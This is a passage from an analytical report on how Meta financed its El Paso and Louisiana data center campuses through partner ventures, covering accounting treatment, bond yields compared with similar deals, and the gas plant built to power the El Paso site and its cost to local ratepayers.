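One criticism of the Louisiana accounting is that Meta knows how to operate data centers, while its partner, Blue Owl, is an investment company (*Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project*, 2026). If the venture's success depends on that knowledge, Meta looks like the partner in charge. In 2025 Meta described Blue Owl as having expertise in "digital infrastructure investment", which partly answers the criticism, though choosing investments and running a campus are different skills.

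The argument is weaker in El Paso because BlackRock has acquired Aligned Data Centers, whose business is finding tenants for buildings like these. If Meta left, BlackRock would have people who knew how to find another tenant.

Meta's management contracts also leave open whether it controls the venture. A manager that carries out the owners' decisions, and that one of them can dismiss, does not have control in the accounting sense. It would therefore help to know whether BlackRock can remove Meta and how much Meta can decide on its own. The leases also limit how much Meta's management can affect the venture's profits. If they are triple-net, a badly run cooling system raises Meta's costs and leaves the rent unchanged. Construction matters more, but Meta has reportedly agreed to cover costs above 105% of the budget, which limits what BlackRock's funds could lose on a badly run project.

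The rent is fixed and large overruns are covered, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about what the campus will be worth without Meta. This is the best argument for Meta's emphasis on remarketing.

But the guarantee weakens that argument, because it protects the venture from a poor sale. Suppose Meta leaves El Paso after four years, when the threshold is $11.6 billion, and BlackRock's skillful negotiating raises the sale price from $7 billion to $9 billion. The venture ends up with $11.6 billion either way, and the extra $2 billion reduces Meta's guarantee payment from $4.6 billion to $2.6 billion. If the price instead rises from $13 billion to $15 billion, which is above the threshold, the venture keeps the gain.

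Remarketing therefore affects the venture's results mainly when the campus is worth more than the threshold. Meta's decision to record nothing for the guarantee is also easier to defend in that case. The two conclusions rely on the same assumption about future prices, so a crash in the value of data centers would weaken both. Meta acknowledges part of this connection by listing expected guarantee payments among the factors it considered in deciding who controls the Louisiana venture. It must also keep reviewing that decision as circumstances change.

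### The case for it

Outside investors own 80% of the campus and would get most of any gain. If Meta left El Paso in 2032 and the venture sold the campus for $20 billion, BlackRock's side would receive $16 billion. It could repay the roughly $11 billion it still owed on the bond and keep close to $5 billion of profit and returned capital. An ordinary lender would get back only its money plus interest. If Meta recorded the deal as a loan, its accounts would not show that it had sold most of any gain on the campus.

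Meta can also leave. By recording 20 years of rent, it would tell investors that it owed money for the 2040s, which no contract obliges it to pay. If demand for computing collapsed or moved to places with cheaper power, Meta could leave El Paso by 2032, and a liability based on 20 years would have been more than three times too large.

Meta's right to leave is worth little if property values crash, because the guarantee would then make leaving expensive. How closely the leases resemble long-term debt therefore depends on a property market that does not exist yet.

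Meta's decision not to consolidate the venture looks defensible if BlackRock really does make the remarketing decisions. Recording the guarantee at zero also appears to follow the rules, but the zero is not an estimate that the guarantee will cost nothing. The rule is more open to criticism than Meta's use of it, because it lets a company report a 30% risk and a 1% risk in the same way.

### The auditor and the rating agencies

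Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), listed the decision not to consolidate the Louisiana project as a *critical audit matter* in Meta's annual report for 2025, according to Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026). US auditors use this label for important items that required especially difficult, subjective or complex judgment. Wallstreetcn calls it a rare warning, which is fair if it means that the decision was a close call. EY accepted Meta's accounting.

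EY's comments came months before the El Paso deal. Meta's quarterly reports are unaudited, so the annual report for 2026, due in early 2027, should contain the first audited accounts that include the El Paso venture. EY could well add a second critical audit matter in that report, or widen the existing one to cover both ventures.

Rating agencies can add an obligation to a company's debt even if the company has not recorded it. S&P chose not to do this for the Louisiana guarantee, and Moody's warning about leases concerned the industry in general.

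S&P's published comments on the El Paso venture mostly concern the bond. A rating agency can consistently rely on Meta's guarantee when it rates a project's bonds and leave the guarantee out of Meta's own debt, as S&P did in Louisiana, because a guarantee can protect bondholders even if Meta is unlikely to have to pay. The risk to Meta is greater when one event could trigger several guarantees. Meta now has two, with opening thresholds of about $41 billion in total, and a glut of data centers could lead to payments on both.

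### What investors can learn from the notes

The most informative number in the notes is the *maximum exposure to loss*, which companies disclose for variable interest entities they do not consolidate. Meta put it at $45.99 billion for Louisiana as of 31 March, about 19 times the value of its stake on the balance sheet. The table breaks down that figure and an estimate for El Paso at closing, in billions of dollars. The El Paso estimate uses the same formula, the terms announced in July, and Louisiana's ratio of rent to cost.

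| | Louisiana | El Paso (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Meta's stake | 2.37 | 1.3 |
| Construction money Meta still owes | About 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Rent for the first four years | 12.31 | 6.4 |
| Highest guarantee threshold | About 28 | 13 |
| Maximum exposure | 45.99 | About 22 |

Both totals are far above the campuses' construction costs because they add four years of rent to a guarantee that covers almost all of those costs. Meta would lose the full amount only if it paid all the rent and then left a campus that nobody would buy at any price. Even then, it would have used the buildings for four years, and the threshold would have fallen before it could leave. Roughly $22 billion is therefore an upper limit for these four items.

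The Louisiana total has no separate item for construction overruns, so a total calculated the same way for El Paso might leave out Meta's promise to cover them.

Investors also could not rely on the figure to detect trouble, because it is based on contract terms. It rose only from $45.95 billion to $45.99 billion in the first quarter of 2026 because, as Meta paid for construction, its stake grew and the money it still owed shrank by nearly as much. The guarantee's part of the total would have been the same even if the market value of data centers had halved in those three months.

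Company-wide totals are harder to use. Rijo (2026), in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*, reports that Meta's third-quarter filing listed $454.52 billion of commitments it cannot cancel, mostly for AI infrastructure. In March, Meta had reported $237.67 billion of such commitments and, separately, $182.88 billion of leases that had not started. If Rijo's figure uses the same definition, the total nearly doubled in six months. If it also includes the leases, the comparable March figure is $420.55 billion, and the increase is 8%. Either way, El Paso's first four years of rent would be too small to stand out in the total.

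Rijo also points out that the filing includes future payments and data center contracts that are not in Meta's earnings announcement. An investor who reads only the announcement will miss most of what Meta owes outside its balance sheet.

The Louisiana note shows how Meta reached its conclusions but lacks the detail needed to check them. It gives the opening threshold but omits the amounts for later years and the value of the campus without Meta. An investor needs both missing figures to work out the cost of leaving. Meta also left them out of its July announcement on El Paso.

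## Two comparable financings, in Louisiana and Michigan

Meta sold most of the Hyperion data center campus in Louisiana to investors in October 2025 and did the same in El Paso in July 2026. The two deals have the same tenant and almost the same contracts, so comparing them shows how far the bond market moved in between. During that period, developers in Michigan borrowed $14 billion for a campus nearly as large as El Paso's. Their tenant is Oracle, a software and cloud computing company with weaker credit than Meta but a much longer lease.

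### Hyperion and Beignet Investor

Meta announced the Hyperion venture on 21 October 2025. Blue Owl Capital's funds took 80% and Meta kept 20%, and they agreed to split about $27 billion of development costs in the same proportions. At 2.064 gigawatts, the campus costs about $13 billion per gigawatt, compared with $14 billion in El Paso. Meta's leases and its 16-year guarantee work as they do in El Paso. Global Finance's *The New Power Of Private Credit* puts Meta's share of the construction money at $5.76 billion, a fifth of $28.8 billion. That total is close to 105% of the budget, and Meta alone pays for overruns above 105%.

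Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and Meta received a payment of about $3 billion. Meta did not say what its land and unfinished buildings were worth, but the same calculation as for El Paso suggests about $4.75 billion. After the payment, Meta would have had $1.75 billion in the venture, or 20% of the total. MTS guesses only $2 billion to $3 billion for the land and buildings, but at that value Meta would have taken out at least as much as it put in and still owned a fifth of the campus.

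The borrower was Beignet Investor, which holds Blue Owl's stake just as Sopaipilla Investor holds BlackRock's. On 16 October 2025, Beignet sold $27.294 billion of amortizing notes due on 30 May 2049, at a spread of 2.25 percentage points. Only S&P rated the notes, at A+. PIMCO, a large bond manager, bought about $18 billion, and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion. Fortune (2025) called the sale the largest private-debt offering ever.

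MTS gives the interest rate as 6.581%, while a slide in CreditSights' *Convergence or Collision* gives 6.681%. The lower figure is almost certainly right. *Study*, by an investor who blogs as findvalue23, also gives 6.58% and reports that the notes sold at face value. The coupon and yield would therefore be equal, so that distinction can't explain the discrepancy. The slide probably has one wrong digit, which would change the annual interest on a bond of this size by $27 million.

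The buyers of Beignet Investor's notes got a bargain. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) reports that the notes rose by about 10 points, or 10 cents per dollar of face value, when trading began. This gave the buyers a paper profit of about $2.7 billion. If Beignet repays the principal in equal yearly installments from 2029, a price of 110 cents on the dollar means a yield of about 5.6%, a full percentage point less than it had agreed to pay. PIMCO's role may explain the low initial price, because a borrower that needs one investor to take two-thirds of a record bond has little bargaining power.

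### El Paso and Hyperion, term by term

S&P analyst Viviane Gosselin called the El Paso deal almost a copy of Hyperion, according to *AI烧钱开始涨价！Meta再融资120亿美元，借钱成本明显上升*, 赵's Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

| Term | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Capacity | 2.064 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt |
| Development cost | About $27 billion | About $14 billion |
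| Owner of 80% | Blue Owl's funds | BlackRock's funds |
| Partner's cash at the start | About $7 billion | About $4.9 billion |
| Cash paid to Meta | About $3 billion | About $1 billion |
| Leases | Four years, up to 20 with extensions | The same |
| Rent starts | June 2029 | 2028 |
| Guarantee | 16 years, about $28 billion at first | 16 years, about $13 billion at first |
| Overruns Meta covers | Above 105% of budget | Above 105% of budget |
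| Bond | $27.294 billion | $12.55 billion |
| Yield at sale | 6.581% | 7.534% |
| Spread at sale | 2.25 points | 2.875 points |
| Final maturity | May 2049 | November 2048 |
| Ratings | A+ (S&P) | A+ (S&P), AA- (Fitch and KBRA) |
| Main buyers | PIMCO, BlackRock | Not disclosed |

Beignet Investor borrowed slightly more than its campus will cost, whereas the El Paso bond equals 90% of that project's cost. The difference comes mostly from the construction schedule. Hyperion's rent starts more than three and a half years after the bond sale, so interest before then comes to about $6.5 billion, or 24% of development costs, compared with about 16% in El Paso. MTS counts Blue Owl's $7 billion as equity on top of the bond, but Meta said that debt would fund part of Blue Owl's capital, so the two figures probably overlap.

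According to findvalue23, Meta must pay full rent at Hyperion from June 2029 even if the buildings are late, and it gets the money back gradually as credits. If the El Paso contracts have the same clause, an ordinary construction delay would not interrupt the bondholders' income, which would help explain why the El Paso insurance includes so little cover for delays. Bondholders would still be exposed to Meta's right to leave after a serious accident.

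MTS also cites Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan as saying that Meta guarantees Blue Owl a minimum return. If he is right and BlackRock has the same promise, the funds carry much less risk than 80% owners normally would. But there is reason to doubt this, because Meta's stake, its unpaid construction money, four years of rent and the guarantee's threshold add up to almost exactly the maximum exposure that Meta reports for Hyperion. A separate return guarantee would have to be part of one of those items.

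In early 2026 IFR doubted that Hyperion could serve as a template, because another auditor might not accept such a close judgment on whether Meta controls the venture. Five months later Meta reused the structure almost unchanged. Hyperion has therefore served as a template for Meta, but a different auditor could still reach a different conclusion for another company.

### What the higher yield costs

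The El Paso notes yield 0.953 percentage points more than the 6.581% that Hyperion's yielded at sale. On $12.55 billion, the difference adds about $120 million a year in interest until Sopaipilla Investor starts repaying principal. With equal installments over 20 years, each yearly payment is then about $88 million higher than it would be at Hyperion's yield. The extra cost totals about $2 billion, including the construction period.

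Part of the increase is in Treasury yields and part is in the spread:

| | Hyperion | El Paso | Increase | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury yield | 4.331% | 4.659% | 0.328 | $41 million |
| Spread | 2.250 | 2.875 | 0.625 | $78 million |
| Total | 6.581% | 7.534% | 0.953 | $120 million |

By this calculation, the wider spread accounts for two-thirds of the increase, but the banks may have used different Treasuries as benchmarks. 金融界 reports that El Paso's benchmark was the 10-year. The 10-year yielded about 4% in mid-October 2025, so Hyperion's 4.33% benchmark was probably a longer Treasury or a blend of several. Measured against the 10-year on both dates, the spread rose by about 0.3 percentage points, and higher Treasury yields account for the other 0.65. 赵 reports that some investors wanted a risk premium about 0.4 points above Hyperion's before the El Paso sale, and that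 difference falls between the two estimates of how much the spread rose.

The later price of the Hyperion notes is better evidence, because it avoids the question of benchmarks. On 23 July 2026, four days before the El Paso sale, they traded at about 96 cents on the dollar. With equal installments from 2029, that price implies a yield of about 7.1%, up about half a percentage point since the notes were issued, although neither the campus nor the contracts had changed. The El Paso notes were sold at a yield roughly 0.4 points higher still, but most of that gap closed when they rallied, so very little of the total increase was specific to El Paso.

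The market had moved by more than 0.95 points. The yield on the Hyperion notes rose about 1.5 points by July, from the 5.6% at which they traded after their first rally. Hindustan Times' *The Price to Finance the AI Data Center Boom Is Rising* (2026) attributes the higher rate to how much new debt AI companies were selling. This fits the fall in Hyperion's price, though rising Treasury yields also contributed.

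### The Michigan financing

On 24 April 2026 the developer Related Digital (2026) and the investment firm Blackstone announced financing for a $16 billion campus in Saline Township, in southeastern Michigan. Oracle will rent it to provide computing power for OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Oracle’s US$16bil data centre financing wraps* (2026) reports that Blackstone supplied about $2 billion of equity and that PIMCO bought about $10 billion of the $14 billion of notes. The notes are due in 2045, have a 7.5% coupon and sold at 98.75 cents on the dollar, for a yield of about 7.65%. Negotiations with investors stopped and started for months.

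The borrower, RD Michigan Property Owner I, owns the 974-megawatt campus itself, so its noteholders have more direct exposure to the buildings than the El Paso bondholders do. An Oracle subsidiary signed four triple-net leases, and KBRA reports that its parent, Oracle Corporation, guarantees them.

Oracle guarantees the rent on its campus, while Meta guarantees how much its campus will be worth if it leaves. If both companies no longer wanted their buildings after four years, Meta could let its leases expire and make a single payment for any shortfall in value, up to the threshold, but Oracle would have to keep paying rent. KBRA did not need to assume any renewal for the notes to be repaid, so Oracle's leases must run until about 2045. If the notes repay principal in equal installments from early 2028, the rent comes to about $1.7 billion a year, and Oracle would still owe about 13 years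 of it after those four years, even if the campus were worthless.

Other terms also favor the Michigan lenders. Rent starts on a fixed date, and Oracle cannot end its lease if delivery is late. But Oracle, unlike the tenant in El Paso, has not promised to pay for large cost overruns. The contractor works under a guaranteed maximum price, the budget includes a reserve of about 12%, and Related Digital's parent company gives a limited guarantee during construction.

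Despite these terms, KBRA rated the notes BBB, five steps below the AA- it gave El Paso. It considered the project strong and the construction risk well controlled. The amount of rent left after debt payments doesn't explain the difference either, since KBRA expects the Michigan rent to average 1.14 times the payments, and MTS gives about 1.12 times for Hyperion.

Oracle's credit best explains the rating. KBRA writes that it could upgrade the notes once the campus is operating if Oracle's credit improves, and downgrade them if it worsens. Clifford Chance explains that the tenant's credit and the guarantee cap a bond's rating. A good lease can bring the rating up to that cap but not above it. Capacity reports that by July S&P had cut Oracle to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, citing Oracle's spending on AI and its reliance on a few customers. The Michigan noteholders rely on Oracle's promise,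 and Oracle's ability to keep it depends partly on OpenAI.

Capacity contrasts Meta, which uses special-purpose vehicles, with Oracle, which borrows in its own name. The Michigan deal shows that Oracle does both.

### Borrowing costs at other projects

Two later bonds help show how much investors charge when a tenant has weak credit. 鲍 reports in *科技基建融资代价高昂，黑石QTS以垃圾债利率发行投资级债券，认购达六倍* that QTS, a data center company owned by Blackstone, borrowed $3.9 billion in August 2026 for a site in Georgia connected with Microsoft. In September, a company affiliated with Blue Owl borrowed $1.1 billion for a 76-megawatt site in Virginia. The tenant, on a 15-year lease, is CoreWeave, a provider of AI computing with a junk credit rating. The bond's yield was 2.7 percentage points above the average for bonds with the same rating, according to 赵 in *AI算力融资正被重新定价*.

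| Project and tenant | Sold | Term | Rating | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, Meta | October 2025 | To 2049, amortizing | A+ | 6.581% |
| Michigan, Oracle | April 2026 | To 2045, amortizing | BBB | About 7.65% |
| El Paso, Meta | July 2026 | To 2048, amortizing | A+ | 7.534% |
| Georgia, Microsoft | August 2026 | Five years | Investment grade | 7.228% |
| Virginia, CoreWeave | September 2026 | Five years | BB- | 9.25% |

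The Georgia and Virginia bonds have the same term and sold about a month apart, so most of the two-point gap between their yields probably reflects the difference in tenants. The Georgia bond also makes El Paso's yield look less unusual, because QTS attracted orders for about six times the amount on offer and still paid over 7.2% to borrow for only five years.

A strong company's involvement in a project does not always secure favorable financing. CleanSpark, which is developing a data center for Meta, had to offer investors big concessions, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. The law firm Clifford Chance compares two projects by one developer that came to market about six weeks apart. Investors accepted a yield about 0.2 percentage points lower on the project where a highly rated technology company rented the space directly than on the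 one where such a company guaranteed an unrated tenant's rent, though the firm cautions that timing and construction terms also differed.

### When Meta chooses a venture

Meta announced the Hyperion expansion, which it owns alone, in July 2026, the month of the El Paso deal. Quartz reports that Hyperion's estimated cost rose from $27 billion to more than $50 billion. If the new figure includes the original campus, Meta is adding at least $23 billion of construction without a partner, far more than the total cost of El Paso. Meta evidently does not need a partner just because a project is large.

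Meta may want to own the capacity it is surest of needing and rent the rest on four-year terms. If demand fell, it could move its work in Louisiana into its own buildings and give up the leased ones next door. The expansion may also have stayed out of the Hyperion venture because adding buildings and debt would probably have required the bondholders' consent.

But Meta may not have sold the expansion yet. It owned all of El Paso for the first nine months of construction, and it also started building Hyperion before bringing in investors. If it repeats this pattern, a Hyperion expansion that Meta owns in 2026 could belong mostly to a partner in 2027. Two ventures are too few to rule that out, and Meta completed the second one despite July's higher yields.

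### Tenant credit, contract design and market timing

Market timing explains nearly all of the El Paso bonds' higher yield compared with Hyperion's. The two deals have the same tenant, the same S&P rating, and nearly identical contracts. The El Paso bonds also had ratings from Fitch and KBRA, which Hyperion's lacked, but their yield was still higher.

Both bonds cost more than Meta's own because of how their contracts are designed. According to findvalue23, Meta's bonds due in 2053 yielded 5.44% when Beignet Investor sold its notes at 6.58%, a gap of 1.1 percentage points. In El Paso the gap was probably about one point. The blog estimates that the Hyperion structure will cost about $6.5 billion more than ordinary Meta debt over 24 years, assuming a one-point gap and no repayment of principal until 2049. If the principal is repaid in equal installments from 2029, the extra cost is closer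 to $4.4 billion.

Investors may also have become less willing to treat these ventures' debt like Meta's own. After its first rally, the Hyperion bond yielded only about 0.2 percentage points more than Meta's debt, and a column in Advisor Perspectives (2025) argued that managers such as PIMCO saw Beignet as a Meta subsidiary. The El Paso notes probably still yielded about 0.7 percentage points more than Meta's debt after they rallied. Capacity's view that investors now demand more yield for debt kept off Meta's balance sheet is therefore plausible. However, a few large holders owned most of the Hyperion notes, and early prices can be misleading when so few investors hold the debt.

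The tenants' credit explains the five-step gap between KBRA's ratings of El Paso and Michigan, but its effect on the yield is harder to see. Michigan paid only about 0.1 percentage points more than El Paso, because it borrowed in April, before Meta's own borrowing costs had risen as far. A fairer comparison is with the 20-year notes that Meta sold that month at 6.2%, about 1.45 points less than Michigan paid. If the project structure added about one point to Michigan's yield, as it did for Meta, then Oracle's weaker credit added a little under half a point. Oracle's credit probably added more than that, because Michigan's long leases and its lenders' closer claim on the buildings should have made its structure cheaper than Meta's.

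## The gas plant and the electricity supply

The campus needs far more electricity than El Paso Electric, the local utility, can deliver today. To close part of the gap, the utility plans to build McCloud, a 366-megawatt gas plant on 31 acres beside the campus. The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved the plant on 3 December 2026. It required Meta to pay all the plant's costs, according to *Texas PUC approves El Paso Electric’s $500M gas plant to serve Meta* (Walton, 2026). The city had fought the application for much of the year because it feared that El Paso households would eventually pay.

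### Power year by year

Meta asked for 220 megawatts, and the commission approved a special rate for that load in 2025. El Paso Electric has since raised its forecast of Meta's demand to more than 440 megawatts by 2027 and possibly one gigawatt by 2029, according to Argus Media's *Meta funds El Paso nat gas plant as interim power fix* (2026). Kelly Tomblin, the utility's chief executive, said the first 220 megawatts would come from existing resources and that Meta would fund the next 220, Cleanview reports.

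| Year | Load the utility expects | Planned supply |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | More than 440 megawatts | 220 from existing plants, up to 366 from McCloud |
| 2028 | Not reported | The same, plus new solar farms and batteries on the grid |
| 2029 | Up to 1,000 megawatts | The same, plus a new gas plant if the utility signs a contract for it |

The forecast for 2027 seems to conflict with Meta's schedule, in which the first capacity comes online in 2028. El Paso Electric may be counting the power Meta has reserved, or the power Meta needs to test equipment before the halls open. If Meta's servers arrive in 2028, the plant could be several months late without delaying the campus.

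McCloud also looks too big for the next 220 megawatts. Transformer Magazine describes the campus as two regions, with 220 megawatts planned for Region 1 and the gas plant serving Region 2. A plant that runs apart from the grid needs spare generators because it has no other backup when one fails. But 220 megawatts would take only 489 of McCloud's 813 generators, leaving two-fifths idle. Some of this spare capacity is probably room for growth.

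At full size, the one-gigawatt campus would need power equal to 42% of El Paso Electric's record demand. That record, 2,384 megawatts, was set in July 2023, El Paso Matters (2023) reported, and later summers may have passed it. The utility has underestimated demand before, since the 2023 record already exceeded the peak it had forecast two years earlier for 2030.

The campus is even larger relative to the utility's other customers in energy use than in peak demand, because El Paso Electric expects it to average about 90% of its maximum. If the other customers average about 1,200 megawatts, half of their 2023 peak, a one-gigawatt campus averaging 900 megawatts would use three-quarters as much electricity as all of them combined.

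Existing plants and McCloud add up to 586 megawatts, 414 short of the data center's one gigawatt. In an April 2026 filing, El Paso Electric listed nine projects it had chosen from 101 bids to serve its Texas customers. Together they include 375 megawatts of solar, 645 of batteries and 612 of gas. The solar farms and most of the batteries should start operating in 2028, followed by a 450-megawatt gas project in 2029 and a 162-megawatt one in 2030.

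Batteries only store power, and 375 megawatts of solar panels would average perhaps 110 megawatts over a year. A data center that runs all night would depend mainly on the two gas projects. El Paso Electric was still negotiating contracts for both in April. It had asked for the bids in July 2025, almost nine months before Meta committed to the full gigawatt, to meet growing demand from all its Texas customers. The utility could buy some power from other western utilities if its transmission lines can carry it, but the last 400 megawatts are still the least certain part of the plan. If they come late, Meta could be paying rent on finished halls it cannot fully power.

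### Why 813 small generators

Each of McCloud's generators burns natural gas and produces at most 450 kilowatts. Enchanted Rock, which specializes in such equipment, will build and operate the plant for El Paso Electric. Enchanted Rock has never built a plant this large.

The utility chose small generators because it could get them sooner. It told the commission that large gas turbines would take up to three years to procure, so a turbine ordered when it applied in December 2025 might not have arrived until late 2028. It also considered solar panels and batteries, at least briefly. It wrote that they could "theoretically" do the job but would need thousands of acres beside the campus, which are not available, according to Inside Climate News' *Meta Wants Data Center in Sunny El Paso*.

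The land estimate is reasonable. If solar panels average 30% of their maximum output, supplying a constant 220 megawatts would require about 730 megawatts of panels. At six acres per megawatt, those would cover about 4,400 acres, more than four times the area of the campus. But the panels could be built elsewhere if the grid could carry their power, so the main obstacle is the grid, which El Paso Electric says it cannot expand as quickly as Meta's load will grow.

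Small generators also suit a plant with no backup. If one fails, the campus loses 0.45 megawatts, whereas the failure of a single large turbine could shut down half of Region 2. But the City of El Paso argued in testimony, summarized in its *City Opposes Proposed McCloud Generation CCN* (2026), that the utility had not adequately studied reliability, Enchanted Rock's experience or the record of similar projects.

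The price of speed is high. In January Perez (2026) reported a construction estimate of $473 million. By June it was $551.8 million, 17% more. Newman 6, a gas unit that El Paso Electric built a few years ago, is the obvious comparison:

| | McCloud | Newman 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 366 megawatts | 228 megawatts |
| Construction cost | $551.8 million | $217 million |
| Cost per kilowatt | About $1,510 | About $950 |
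| Average cost of its electricity, per megawatt-hour | $41.70 | $22.54 |

The comparison with Newman 6 makes the alternative look somewhat cheaper than it would be now, because turbines have become more expensive. But the city, using newer figures, also said McCloud would cost substantially more than the turbines in El Paso Electric's own resource plan, which use less fuel and last longer.

El Paso Electric did not seek competing bids for McCloud, although it ran a competition that drew 101 bids for its other new resources that same year. According to the city, the utility picked McCloud at the direction of Meta's subsidiary Wurldwide. The choice is easy to defend for Meta, because the plant costs about 4% as much as the $14 billion campus, and delaying the campus by a year could cost more than the plant. A cheaper plant that opened in 2029 would have been better for anyone else who might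 have to pay for it later.

### What would be left to pay after five years

El Paso Electric will own the plant and plans to pay for construction with its own cash, equity and debt, according to Transformer Magazine. It will then recover the money from Meta through a rate that the commission approves. Press accounts often say that Meta is funding the plant, but it will do so only through this rate.

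Utility rates generally cover a power plant's fuel and upkeep, depreciation (a yearly share of the construction cost), and a return on the part of that cost customers have not yet repaid. Utilities make their profit from this return. Mendoza-Moyers points out that El Paso Electric, which a J.P. Morgan investment fund bought in 2020, therefore has a reason to welcome large projects.

In its application, El Paso Electric proposed that Meta pay these costs during the bridge period of one to five years. It would then ask to connect the plant to the grid and add the remaining cost to the rates of all its customers. That amount depends mostly on how fast Meta pays depreciation.

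Suppose the plant costs $551.8 million, and El Paso Electric spreads depreciation evenly over 20 years and earns 7.7% a year on the unpaid balance. That rate is the average of a 6% return on debt, which is invented for this example, and a 9.4% return to shareholders on equity. Judges recommended the 9.4% in the utility's last rate case, according to KVIA, a local television station. The example leaves out fuel, upkeep and taxes.

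Meta would then pay $27.6 million of depreciation a year, or $138 million over five years. The other $414 million, three-quarters of the construction cost, would still be unpaid. A different depreciation period changes the result a great deal:

| Depreciation period | Meta's payments over five years, including the return | Cost left after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $679 million | $0 |
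| 10 years | $446 million | $276 million |
| 20 years | $329 million | $414 million |
| 30 years | $290 million | $460 million |

In the 20-year case, the plant would cost customers about $60 million in its sixth year, not counting fuel and upkeep. Meta would pay part of that as a customer, leaving about $42 million for the other customers if the campus accounts for 30% of demand by then. Split equally among the utility's 470,000 customers (El Paso Electric, 2026), that is about $89 a year each, or $7.40 a month. A typical household would pay less than that because businesses use more power, but the amount is still noticeable next to the average monthly bill, which KVIA put at $96 before the last rate increase.

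The amount each customer pays also depends on how many customers share the cost. El Paso Electric has customers in both Texas and New Mexico, and in February the City of El Paso (2026) welcomed a decision to split the cost of Newman 6 between the two states. If regulators assigned the cost of McCloud to Texas customers alone, each of them would pay more than in the example.

The plant would cost customers $414 million, or about $1,130 per kilowatt, which is a fair price only if El Paso is short of power in the early 2030s. The city argued that the need for the plant after 2029 depends on further growth in data centers.

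The dates make this risk larger. If McCloud starts in 2027 and the bridge period lasts five years, the plant joins the grid in 2032, probably the first year Meta can leave the campus. If Meta left then, El Paso Electric would have 366 megawatts of expensive capacity, and possibly two newer gas plants, with no data center to use them until the venture found another tenant. The bridge period could also end early, and if it ended after only one year, $524 million would remain.

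### The case before the state commission

Before a Texas utility builds a power plant, it needs a *certificate of convenience and necessity*, which requires showing the commission that the plant serves a public need. El Paso Electric applied for McCloud's certificate in December 2025. The following month the El Paso City Council voted to intervene, which made the city a party to the case with the right to submit evidence.

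In 2025, before the commission approved the rate for the first 220 megawatts, Commissioner Courtney Hjaltman had already raised the concern that other customers could pay part of the cost of serving Meta. El Paso Electric promised in writing to "provide evidence" in its next rate case that they were not doing so. It also said that Meta's rate covered the full cost of service and contained no discount. The promise gave regulators a chance to check for a subsidy but included no remedy if the evidence showed one.

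McCloud raised the same concern on a larger scale. Jacob Reyes, a utility spokesman, said in January that Meta was "fully responsible for all associated costs" (Boulard, 2026, *El Paso Electric Announces Plans for 366 Megawatt Electric Plant*). This was accurate for the bridge period but misleading about the plant's whole life, since the application described moving the cost into everyone's rates afterward. Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas, told Argus Media there was little precedent for a utility plant built as a temporary bridge for one customer. He said regulators would still have to divide up operating costs, maintenance and depreciation, even if that customer had paid for construction.

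Settlement talks between the city and the utility failed in the spring. In June the city asked the commission to reject the application. Its attorney, Karla Nieman, said El Paso Electric had declined to give assurances that would have held families and businesses harmless. The city's testimony also said that the utility had not analyzed long-term costs or studied customer rates. Without that work, nobody could tell the commission what the plant would cost other customers.

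Two administrative law judges, who hear evidence in such cases and advise the commission, held a hearing scheduled for 8 and 9 July (City of El Paso, *City Continues Advocacy for Ratepayer Protections*, 2026). Governor Greg Abbott had issued a directive in June on data centers and household electric bills, and state regulators were drafting protections. Later in July, the city asked the state to extend the new rules to places outside the ERCOT grid, such as El Paso (City of El Paso, *City Urges State to Extend Data Center Ratepayer Protections to El Paso*, 2026).

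On 23 September, the judges advised the commission to approve McCloud only with protections that kept other customers from paying its construction and operating costs for the life of the plant. Without those protections, they would recommend denial. If El Paso Electric later wanted other customers to pay, it would have to return to the commission and justify the change, according to Ramirez (2026), in *City Council authorizes ongoing negotiations to protect ratepayers from Meta data center*.

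The judges also agreed with much of the city's criticism. City officials said the judges found that El Paso Electric had not adequately considered alternatives or shown that McCloud was the most cost-effective choice. Pskowski reported that the utility had considered only gas. Recommending the plant despite this finding makes more sense if Meta alone pays for it, because whether McCloud is good value then matters much less. The utility did not publicly dispute that principle and said Wurldwide would pay all costs, according to *El Paso Electric's application for natural gas plant clears first hurdle* (Suarez, 2026).

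Five days after the recommendation, the city council authorized a counteroffer for a "full hold harmless", which would also protect customers from indirect losses. For example, El Paso Electric sells surplus power to other utilities and credits part of what it earns to its customers' bills. If the data center uses up 220 megawatts of existing capacity, the utility will have less surplus to sell and the credits will shrink. Customers could therefore pay more because of Meta even if they paid nothing for McCloud.

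The commission's December approval requires Meta to pay all costs associated with the plant. If this requirement has the same scope as the judges' condition, Meta remains responsible for the $414 million in the example after McCloud joins the grid, unless El Paso Electric persuades a later commission to reassign it. The requirement does not clearly cover the lost credits, which are a cost of serving the first 220 megawatts from existing plants.

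The commissioners also called on state lawmakers to address the cost issue, Walton reports, which suggests they doubted that an order in a single case could settle it. A future commission can revisit the decision, and a customer may stop wanting a plant's power while the plant is still operating. If Meta left El Paso in 2032, other customers would be protected from the plant's costs only if Meta had a binding duty to keep paying or had put up collateral. El Paso Electric is familiar with such requirements, as its *Powering Responsible and Innovative Growth in Southern New Mexico* (2026) describes service agreements and financial security as the way to make sure that large customers there cover their own costs.

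Meta has a public reason to accept such terms. Argus Media links the arrangement to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a White House-backed commitment by large technology companies to pay for the power and infrastructure their data centers need. The original application satisfied the pledge for the first five years and left the years after that to be settled later.

### The air permit and the plant's emissions

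McCloud needs an air permit from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, separate from the utility commission's vote. Abbott paused approvals of data centers' grid connections in August during an audit, and regulators were resuming environmental permits for data centers by late November, according to the Associated Press' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). McCloud is a utility's power plant with no grid connection at first, so the pause may not have applied to it. A delay would still matter because the utility hopes to have the plant running in 2027, and satellite images from May showed no generating equipment on the site.

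Switchgear Magazine notes that the generators use no water but release carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. Nitrogen oxides are the bigger concern in El Paso because they react with other pollutants in sunlight to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog, and the city has more than 300 sunny days a year. Inside Climate News reports that El Paso consistently ranks among the worst US cities for ozone.

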